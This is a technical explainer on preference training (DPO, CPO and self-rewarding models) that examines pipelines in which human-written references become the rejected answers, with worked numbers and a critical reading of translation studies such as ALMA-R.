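# Preference training that ranks model outputs above human-written references

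## How a human-written text becomes the rejected answer

In preference training, a developer takes two answers to the same prompt, labels one as better, and adjusts a language model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. This stage usually follows one in which the model learns to imitate example answers, many of them written by people. Typically, a model generates both answers in the pair and a person picks the better one. In some pipelines, however, one of the two is a reference answer written by a person, and it is labeled as the worse one. This happens in translation, summarization and general question answering. It reverses the old assumption that the human answer is the standard and the model's answer an approximation to it, and researchers disagree about whether that is progress or a mistake.

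### Probability and imitation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a text the model did not write can be calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token that actually occurs. If the three tokens of a short answer get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer has probability 0.01. For a paragraph the product is tiny, so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the short answer a log-probability of about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely text. Long texts tend to have lower values than short ones because they have more terms to add.

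Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a human answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable weights $\theta$. This makes the human answer more probable, token by token. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that this objective treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. SFT also pulls the model towards all the human answers it is trained on, including poor ones.

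The literature uses "reference" for two unrelated things. It can mean the text a person supplied as an example of a good answer, or it can mean a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, used to measure how much training changes the model. The frozen copy is called the "reference model" or "reference policy". *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), a paper on machine translation, uses $y_{\text{ref}}$ for the human translation and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen model a few paragraphs apart. From here on, "human reference" means the text and "starting model" means the frozen copy.

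### From a pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. People can label the pairs, or language models can do it more cheaply; *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sorts training datasets by which of the two did the labelling. The label is purely comparative, so even an excellent answer is rejected if the other answer is slightly better.

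To turn such labels into something a model can train on, most methods assume that each answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that the scores fix the odds of winning. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when $y_1$ leads by one point, and 0.95 when it leads by three. The model is a convenient simplification that relies on Luce's axiom, which states that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports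 failures of that axiom in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

Nobody observes the rewards directly, so a network called a reward model estimates them. Stiennon and colleagues took a model that had been through SFT, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to give the chosen summary a higher number than the rejected one. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to produce summaries with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They shifted the scale so that the human references averaged zero, so a positive score means the reward model estimates that a summary is better than the average human one.

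Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed in 2023 how to skip the separate reward model. Suppose the goal is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. The best possible model $\pi^*$ for that goal has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

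$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)$$

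$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model (papers write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes since the start of training in the log-probabilities of the chosen answer and the rejected answer $y_r$, respectively. The margin is the whole expression inside $\sigma$. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. With a smaller $\beta$, the log-probabilities must move further to produce the same margin.

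### One pair in numbers

In a hypothetical pair, the chosen answer is a model's output and the rejected answer is a human reference. Each is 40 tokens long, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Log-probability at the start | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: model output | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected: human reference | −90 | −100 | −10 |

The starting values are invented, but it is realistic for the model's text to have the higher probability. They correspond to a typical per-token probability of 0.37 for the model's text and 0.11 for the human's. *Imitate Before Detect* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that software for detecting machine-written text has long relied on such a gap, which arises because the usual ways of sampling from a model favour likely tokens and good human prose often departs from them. Developers also encounter the gap in training. The *Index SLM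 Technical Report* (2026) records that human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning low average probability per token, under the developers' own fine-tuned model.

Before training begins, the model is identical to the starting model. Neither log-probability has changed, so the margin is zero, the implied preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The 50-point lead of the machine's text does not affect the loss, which depends only on changes in the log-probabilities. After training, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2. The logistic function converts this to an implied preference of 0.77 for the chosen answer, and the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26.

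Ten of the twelve points came from making the human text less likely. The model's output is about 7 times as probable as before, while the human reference is about 22,000 times less probable. The loss would be the same if the model's output had risen by ten points and the human text had fallen by two. The pair also has less effect on training as the margin grows, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model still orders it. At a margin of 1.2, that weight is a little under half of what it was at zero.

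The formula doesn't depend on who wrote each text. If the labels were swapped, training would favor the human reference over the machine's answer. Which text is rejected therefore depends on where the labels come from.

### Four routes to the losing label

In translation, the label often comes from an automatic metric. Xu and colleagues took 2,009 sentences for each of five languages paired with English from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with human translations. For each source sentence, they compared the human reference with a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the smaller translation model they wanted to improve. They scored all three with two reference-free metrics, which use only the source and the translation being scored. The candidate with the highest average score became the chosen answer and the lowest became the rejected one, while the middle one was discarded.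 The human reference could therefore be chosen, rejected or discarded. They then trained the model on these pairs with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO.

Some metrics target specific errors rather than overall quality. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) wanted to reduce omissions and invented content, so they ranked human, ChatGPT and DeepL translations by the share of source words that a word-alignment program could match to something in the translation. They discarded pairs whose scores were within 5 points of each other on a 100-point scale, along with pairs that were too similar in meaning, and kept about 20,000 for training with DPO. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human ones were rejected. This kind of score can penalize a translator who condenses a phrase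 on purpose, and the label does not distinguish this from carelessness.

Human raters can also rank human text below a model's output. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts and the short summaries ("TL;DRs") that the posters had added. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, which came from various models and from these human references. In the data behind the final reward models, about 28,200 of some 64,700 comparisons (44%) included a human reference. The reference became the rejected answer whenever the labeler preferred the model's summary. Such a loss does not necessarily show that the model beat a careful human summarizer, because the references came from anonymous posters who had not been asked to summarize well. Most comparisons also went to a single labeler, and labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time, so another person might well have reversed many of the verdicts,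 in either direction.

An AI judge is a language model that does the labeler's job. The developer gives it instructions, a prompt and two answers, and asks which is better, or asks for a score. A widely used judging prompt, reproduced in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Much of the appeal is cost. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that machine labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. They had Google's PaLM 2 relabel the Reddit comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders because order can affect a judge's choice. An AI judge, like a human labeler, could therefore reject the human-written references in that dataset.

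*Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to compare human-written answers with ChatGPT's. The human answers came from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. ChatGPT answered the same instructions, and GPT-4 scored both answers from 0 to 10, twice, with the order switched. ChatGPT's answer became the chosen one in 9,914 pairs and the employee's in 1,997, so ChatGPT won 83% of the decided pairs. More than 3,000 others were ties. A separate reward model, which the same researchers had trained on other preference data, matched GPT-4's verdicts on held-out Dolly pairs 84.6% of the time, its best result on any of five datasets. But always picking ChatGPT would score about 83% on the full set of decided pairs, so high accuracy on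 such data could come from judging quality or just from detecting which answer a machine wrote.

Finally, a developer can choose the winner by a fixed rule instead of scoring the texts. Chen and colleagues collected 500 texts that people had posted online before 2019, mostly academic papers, and had GPT-3.5 polish each one. They then trained a model with the standard DPO loss, always using the polished version as the chosen text and the human original as the rejected one. They wanted the model to strongly favor machine style so that it could help detect that style in other texts, not to write better. *HLPD* (2025) also aims at detection but reverses the labels, so the human text is always chosen over its machine revision. Both approaches can be used for detection, which shows that a label assigned by a fixed rule has little to do with the quality of the text.

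### Pairs with no human answer

Many current pipelines fit none of these descriptions because their pairs contain no human-written answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most popular datasets for this kind of training are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers also followed a fixed rule, but they took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected answers from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes another common method, in which the model being trained generates several answers, an AI judge scores them from 1 to 10, and the best is paired with the worst. In self-rewarding training, the model grades its own answers.

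Developers can drop human text from preference pairs without having judged it worse than the model's. The Index SLM developers first used human refusals as the *chosen* answers to unsafe requests. The model began to refuse too often and lose other skills, so they switched to refusals it had generated itself. This is evidence that it is hard to train a model towards text unlike its usual output, but it doesn't show whether the human refusals were worse.

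### Where the views part

Some researchers think human references are too weak to be the training target. Xu and colleagues argue that imitation limits a model to the quality of the text it imitates. When a machine's answer is better than the human one, they argue, it should be preferred, and the human text can serve as a close but worse answer that the model learns to avoid.

Others would keep human text as the preferred answer, because they see it as the model's target and the model's own output as falling short of it. SPIN, for example, always labels the human answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected.

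A more sceptical view is that the ranking reflects the judge's preferences more than the text's quality. If a metric or an AI judge favours length or familiar phrasing, for example, a human reference can lose to a worse text, and the model then learns the same preference in training.

Much of this can be tested. If readers who do not know the source also prefer the machine's text, the case for demoting human references gets stronger, at least for the kind of human text in the test. If AI judges favour machine-written text more than people do, or favour their own text in particular, that would support the sceptics. Even when the judge is right, there is still the question of how pushing down text that was already unlikely affects the rest of a model's probabilities, and whether repeated rounds of such training move the model steadily away from the way people write.

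## The case that human references are too weak to be the target

A model that learns by imitation can at best reproduce the mix of texts it learned from. This follows from the SFT loss. Averaged over all the answers people would write to a prompt, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_{\text{human}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

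$H$ is the entropy (spread) of the human answers, which training cannot change. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones and is never negative. The loss is lowest when KL is zero, where the model gives each answer the same probability that a person would write it. If a tenth of translators drop a clause, the clause will also be missing from a tenth of the translations sampled from that model.

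In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) define the task of translation as producing a translation that people judge at least as good as any other valid one. They see no reason for human skill to set the limit. The average translator does not meet that standard, and the best translator might not either, because readers could in principle prefer a machine's version.

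Real training data also falls short of what skilled people can do. Much of it comes from web pages that software paired automatically. Uhlig and colleagues cite a manual audit that found mismatched meanings in 15% of the sentence pairs in one such collection and 32% in another. Older translation software produced some of the "human" text on the web. Even careful translators tend to write "translationese", which carries over word order and word choice from the source language. Readers consistently prefer text closer to original writing. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza et al., 2024) adds that SFT usually trains on a single human reference per sentence, although most sentences have many valid translations and some are better than others.

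Imitating human references limits a model's quality less strictly than the algebra suggests. Developers often take a model's most probable translation instead of a random sample, and because translators make different mistakes, that translation can contain fewer of them than a typical human one. The model also has knowledge from its earlier training. For example, ALMA, the translation model that Xu and colleagues set out to improve with CPO, was trained in its last stage to imitate human translations, including some from FLORES-200. Yet part of the evidence against human references in their paper is that ALMA's output scored higher.

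### Gold or gilded

Xu and colleagues asked whether "gold" references are only "gilded". They used two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to score the human references and the translations by ALMA and GPT-4. Both metrics are neural networks with about 10 billion parameters, and both had correlated well with human ratings in earlier tests. The comparison covered German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

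| | KIWI-XXL score | Beats the human reference | XCOMET score | Beats the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | | |
| Human reference | 85.31 | – | 88.82 | – |
| ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| **Out of English** | | | | |
| Human reference | 87.85 | – | 94.42 | – |
| ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

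Both models beat the human references in most comparisons when translating into English. The human references had the highest average on both metrics for translation out of English, but the models won a large minority of comparisons. Xu and colleagues conclude that copying references may not be the best way to train a translation model, and that scoring a system by its similarity to them may also be unreliable.

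### Which text was the original

A simple possible explanation for the difference between the two directions is that FLORES-200 began in English. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how professionals translated 3,001 sentences taken from English-language Wikimedia sites. The standard workflow translates only from English, and Xu and colleagues used none of the exceptions, which are some varieties of Arabic and four languages converted from one script to another. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the earlier version of the collection, notes that any source sentence not in English is therefore a human translation.

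In the into-English test, the "human reference" is the English sentence that a contributor to Wikinews, a children's book site or a travel guide originally wrote, and the "source" is a translator's version of it. The metric compares the original with its own translation, so the original loses points if the translator added, dropped or changed something. A machine translating back into English works from the translator's version, changes included, and so tends to match it closely. The 73% and 60% are therefore not evidence that ALMA beats human translators into English, because no human translated these sentences into English.

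Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed reference illustrates the problem. The Chinese source says that Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years. The human reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." Xu and colleagues fault the reference for leaving out the council's full name, which both machine translations include. But the English sentence is the original, and the Chinese translator added the name. The English didn't need it because the previous sentence spells out "Provisional Electoral Council (CEP)". *Fingerspelling within Sign Language Translation* (Tanzer, 2024) reproduces the English sentences in order.

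The translator also seems to have changed the meaning. Martelly was Haiti's president, and "Martelly's fifth CEP" most naturally means the fifth council of that presidency. In the Chinese, Martelly is a repeat member of the council. GPT-4 repeats this error, and ALMA has the council selecting Martelly. Both outputs are closer to the Chinese than the original is, but they are wrong about Haiti. A metric given only the Chinese and the English cannot detect this.

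Half of the pairs that Xu and colleagues built from FLORES are for translation into English, so every human reference rejected in that half was originally written in English. Following the reasoning of Uhlig and colleagues, these references should be good targets for style because they are free of translationese. Training a model against them could teach it to prefer English that has been translated into another language and back.

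For translation out of English, the references are professional translations, and machine translations beat them less than half the time. These references also have flaws. The FLORES quality check covered a 20% sample in each language and required a score of 90 out of 100. In a pilot, Goyal and colleagues found that the most serious problem was translators submitting copied machine translations despite instructions not to. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) offers corrections to the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and Zulu versions.

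Human references also score below some model translations outside FLORES. Xu and colleagues tested on data from WMT, a yearly translation competition. For translation into English, the human references averaged 80.10 on KIWI-XXL, against 81.50 for ALMA and 82.60 for GPT-4. For translation out of English, they scored between the two models. References may well be weak in other collections too, but the training pairs came from FLORES.

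### How many human references lost

Xu and colleagues tabulate where the texts in their pairs came from. Human references make up between 17% (German) and 27% (Czech), and the rest come from ALMA and GPT-4. Each row adds up to 100%, but they do not state whether the table counts chosen texts, rejected texts or both.

The win rates give a rough estimate of how often the human reference ranked last. For translations into English, KIWI-XXL scored ALMA above the reference 73% of the time and GPT-4 above it 79% of the time, so both beat it in 53% to 73% of cases. For translations out of English, the same reasoning gives 0% to 42%. Across both directions, KIWI-XXL alone would have ranked the human text last in 26% to 58% of triplets, and XCOMET alone in 7% to 45%. The actual labels used the average of the two scores, so neither range is exact.

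If the table counted rejected texts, the human share would average 23%, which is below the first range and in the lower half of the second. It more likely counts chosen texts. In that case, the human reference ranked first in about 23% of the triplets. In the other 77%, it either came last and was rejected or came second and was discarded, so the exact number of rejected references is unknown.

### From DPO to CPO

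DPO compares the model in training with the starting model, so a developer has to keep both in memory and run both on every text. CPO removes the starting model. If it is replaced with a uniform distribution, which gives every text the same probability, its two terms cancel and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{prefer}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\big]$$

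Xu and colleagues justify this step with a bound. Suppose that the starting model were an ideal model $\pi_w$ that gives the chosen answer probability 1. Write $a = \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)^\beta$, $b = \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)^\beta$ and $c = \pi_w(y_r \mid x)^\beta$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \frac{ac}{ac + b} = -\log a - \log c + \log(ac + b)$$

The term $-\log c$ does not depend on the weights being trained, so it can be dropped. Since $c$ is at most 1, what remains is no larger than $-\log a + \log(a + b)$, which is the CPO preference loss for that pair. Lowering the CPO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to the dropped term. However, a model that gives one answer probability 1 must give every other answer probability 0, so $c$ is zero and the dropped term is infinite. The bound is therefore better read as motivation for the loss than as a guarantee.

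The second part of CPO keeps the model close to the chosen answers. Xu and colleagues start from a limit on the KL divergence between $\pi_w$ and the model. Because $\pi_w$ puts all its probability on the chosen answer, that divergence reduces to $-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$, the ordinary SFT loss. The full loss adds the two parts with equal weight:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = L_{\text{prefer}} - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

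Removing the starting model changes how strongly training pushes against human text. In the earlier hypothetical pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen machine output started 50 points ahead of the rejected human reference in log-probability. Unlike DPO, CPO includes that lead in the margin, so the margin starts at 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the implied preference is 0.993. The push against the human text is $\beta$ times one minus the implied preference, or about 0.0007, compared with 0.05 under DPO. The SFT term pushes the machine output up with a weight of 1.

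If the human text were chosen instead, the margin would start at −5 and the gradient from the preference term would be about 150 times larger. CPO's preference term mainly affects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. When the rejected text is a human reference to which the model already assigns low probability, most of the training signal comes from imitating the machine's answer.

### What the training gained

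Xu and colleagues trained ALMA for one pass over about 22,000 pairs, adjusting only 12 million added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. They called the result ALMA-R. For comparison, they also trained ALMA on the same data with SFT on the chosen texts alone and with DPO. These are the average scores on the WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022:

| | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
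|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| + SFT | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| + CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

When two systems differ by 1.24 points on either metric, human judges should agree with the metric's ranking about 80% of the time. Three of CPO's four gains over ALMA are larger than that. DPO made the model slightly worse on all four measures, but adding the SFT term to DPO produced notable gains, so plain DPO's failure is not evidence against the preference pairs.

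It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from demoting human references. For translation into English, where the references lost most often, SFT on the chosen texts achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of it on XCOMET. Much of the benefit there came from imitating better-scoring text, without rejecting anything. For translation out of English, SFT did not help, and CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL was three times as large as it was into English, even though the human references lost less often.

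The quality of the rejected text matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones, damaged by deleting and swapping words, the out-of-English KIWI-XXL score fell from 85.74 to 83.13. This supports their idea that a model learns more from rejecting a nearly correct translation than an obviously bad one. Either a human reference or a machine translation can be the nearly correct one. Scores also dropped when they retrained without ALMA's translations and when they retrained without GPT-4's. They report no run without the human references, so their results don't show whether those references were useful as rejected texts.

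### The same metrics for choosing and grading

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the preferred translations in the training data and to evaluate the trained model. A model could therefore score higher just by learning what these metrics reward. They raise this objection themselves and offer several replies.

They rebuilt the pairs using only one metric at a time and found similar gains on both metrics. With pairs chosen by XCOMET alone, the out-of-English KIWI-XXL score still rose to 85.43. But the two metrics belong to the same COMET family, so they may share biases. They then checked the results with BLEURT, a metric from outside that family that compares a translation with the human reference. The BLEURT score rose from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English.

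BLEU, an older metric that counts overlapping words with the human reference, fell instead, from 31.87 to 27.03 for translation out of English. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for strong systems because it penalizes good translations that use different words. This criticism is fair, and the rise in BLEURT suggests that the translations kept their meaning. Still, the fall in BLEU shows that the model's wording moved away from that of human translators.

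SFT and DPO on the same data often failed to raise the scores, but this doesn't show that raising them without real improvement is difficult. Those methods may have been worse at learning what distinguished the chosen texts, and a method that learns better will pick up a metric's biases along with what it measures correctly.

The most direct evidence is a blind evaluation in which four bilingual raters scored 400 Chinese sentences translated into English by ALMA and by ALMA-R. On a scale from 0 to 6, ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R 5.16. ALMA-R won 37.5% of the comparisons, ALMA won 22.2%, and the rest were ties. This is good evidence that training improved the model. But the raters never saw a human reference, so the test does not show that the rejected references were worse than the model outputs ranked above them.

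Agrawal and colleagues later had one professional linguist per language pair rate translations of 200 sentences by ALMA-R and other systems on a scale from 0 to 100. From Chinese to English, ALMA-R scored 66.02, the lowest of five systems, while GPT-4 scored 79.12. From English to German, ALMA-R scored 84.96 and GPT-4 scored 87.98, but the differences between systems were not statistically significant. The Chinese result is less certain because the linguist marked up to a quarter of the source sentences as problematic. It still contrasts with the metrics, which had put ALMA-R within half a point of GPT-4 on an earlier Chinese-to-English test set.

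The same study tested how well metrics can be used to pick the best of several good translations. Choosing by the average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, as Xu and colleagues did, yielded a translation that the linguist rated highest in 45.5% of the German cases and 46.6% of the English ones. Because the linguists often gave several translations the top score, a random choice would have succeeded about 26% and 39% of the time. The metrics therefore provide some information, but not much when all the candidates are strong, as they were in most of the FLORES triplets.

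Xu and colleagues also had about 2,100 human comparisons of translations by Google and GPT-4. Adding the ones with a clear winner to the training data made almost no difference. They suggest this was because of the many ties and "potential human bias", noting that raters sometimes preferred Google's translation where an author preferred GPT-4's. Such disagreement could equally mean that often neither translation was clearly better.

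### Rejection for missing words

Wu and colleagues' word-alignment score supports only the narrower case that some human references leave out or invent content. They saw the many rejected human translations as support for Xu and colleagues' broader conclusion about the quality of human translations.

They also tested the labels directly by running SFT on ALMA separately with the chosen translations and with the rejected ones. The chosen translations, most of them from ChatGPT, gave clearly better BLEU results, even though BLEU rewards similarity to human references. The rejected translations were therefore worse training targets as a group, but the only human translations in that group were the lowest-scoring ones, and they were mixed with low-scoring machine translations.

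DPO on the pairs then reduced the targeted errors. Three volunteers compared the new model with ALMA on the 100 Chinese sentences that ALMA had translated worst. They preferred the new model's translation in 40% of cases and ALMA's in 11%, and the share of translations with no omission rose from 56% to 80%. Across the full test sets, however, BLEU rose slightly and COMET fell. As in the CPO study, the raters compared a model with its predecessor, not with a human translator.

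Some of the data for these pairs came from FLORES-200, so the direction problem applies here too. In the CEP example, the Chinese words for "Haiti" and "Provisional Electoral Council" have little to match in the short English original. The English sentence would probably get a lower word-alignment score for omitting words that the translator had added.

### Passing the ceiling without rejecting human text

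Other researchers accept that imitation is not enough but leave human references out of the preference pairs. Agrawal and colleagues had up to six machine systems translate each sentence and used a metric to pick the best and worst translations. Training TowerInstruct-7B, an open translation model, with CPO on about 18,000 of these pairs raised its COMET score from 84.32 to 85.05 out of English and from 82.77 to 83.14 into English.

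Uhlig and colleagues went further and used only the model's own output. For each English sentence, they sampled 64 translations, added one produced by always taking the most likely next token, and scored them all with a reference-free metric. They used the best as the chosen answer and a random lower-scoring one as the rejected answer. After five rounds of DPO with fresh samples, human evaluators found fewer errors, and BLEURT rose for all 30 target languages, 25 of which had not appeared in the pairs. Average BLEU on a later version of FLORES rose from 34.19 to 35.31. Because all the translation was out of English, human translators had written these references. The model's wording therefore moved closer to theirs, even though the pairs contained no human translations.

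## The case for letting a model grade its own answers

Uhlig and colleagues trained a model on its own translations, but a separate metric decided which ones were better. In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that models more capable than humans will need better feedback than humans can give. A reward model learns from human preferences, so the quality of those preferences limits it. Developers also usually freeze it before they train the main model, so it cannot improve during that training. If the same model writes and scores the answers, training could improve both abilities at once.

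The case for letting a model grade its own answers goes further than the case against human references. Xu and colleagues argued that human answers are too weak to be the target, and Yuan and colleagues add that human judgments may limit models too. The claim about judgments is harder to defend for everyday text, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. It is more plausible for tasks that people cannot judge reliably, but it is also hard to check whether the model judges those tasks any better.

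### The loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The first set had 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers. The second had 1,630 examples of judging, each with a prompt, a human answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A model trained on the first set wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. SFT on both sets produced the first model. Each later round then had five steps:

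1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the pair drops out.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

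The first pass through these steps yielded 3,964 pairs and the second yielded 6,942. The model wrote both answers in every pair, so a human reference is never the rejected answer. Human writing affects the result only through the seed data.

The method still relied on two other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared outputs during training to help decide when to stop. It also relied on the judging examples. Without them, the model tended to give answers a score of 4, leaving only 541 usable pairs in the first pass and 429 in the second, and the resulting models were much weaker.

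The rejected answers were also necessary. When the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the SFT data, the new model won 29% of comparisons with the original SFT model and lost 30%.

### Better answers or longer ones

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. Yuan and colleagues report three rounds, but the first is the SFT model, before any self-grading.

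| | Round 1 (SFT) | Round 2 (DPO) | Round 3 (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The final win rate was well above the 13.87% of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with over a million human annotations. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the advantage over the SFT baseline grew with later models.

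Scores on the mathematics and logical reasoning prompts in AlpacaEval did not improve. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. This makes sense, because picking the best of four answers cannot supply an approach that none of them contains.

The evidence that self-grading improved the judge is weak. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 points when the researchers added the judging examples to the SFT data, but by only three points over the two rounds of self-grading. The test set had 541 answers, so chance could explain much of the smaller rise. Because the test measures agreement with people, it cannot show that a judge has become better than people.

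The growth in answer length makes the win rates harder to interpret, since AI judges tend to favour long answers. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its plain win rate rose in every round, from 16.14% to 28.44%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round and then fell back to 24.01%, so almost all of the apparent gain came with longer answers.

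But length does not explain every result. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta and two universities ran self-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a rule against long answers. They used the shortest answer scored near the top as the preferred one and the longest answer scored near the bottom as the rejected one. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.47% to 35.49%, while the average length grew by only about 3%.

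### Two points for sounding like an assistant

The scoring prompt awards up to five points, one at a time. An answer earns the first for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully, even if the text doesn't seem to come from an AI assistant or resembles a blog post or search result. The fourth requires the answer to be direct, comprehensive, well organized and "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The fifth is for an answer perfectly tailored to the question "by an AI Assistant", with expert knowledge and no extraneous information.

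Read literally, these rules limit ordinary human prose to three points, however good it is. A doctor's newspaper column that answers a health question accurately and elegantly could get a three, while a competent chatbot answer with room for improvement could get a four.

The wording comes from *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which had a different purpose. It sought human-written web text that could serve as training answers for an assistant. A model wrote an instruction that each of 502,133 web passages might answer. A model then rated each pair from 1 to 5 as an example of how an assistant should respond. A 3 meant "helpful but not written by an AI Assistant". The criterion is reasonable for that purpose, because a model trained on passages full of personal anecdotes and references to a comments section will learn to produce them.

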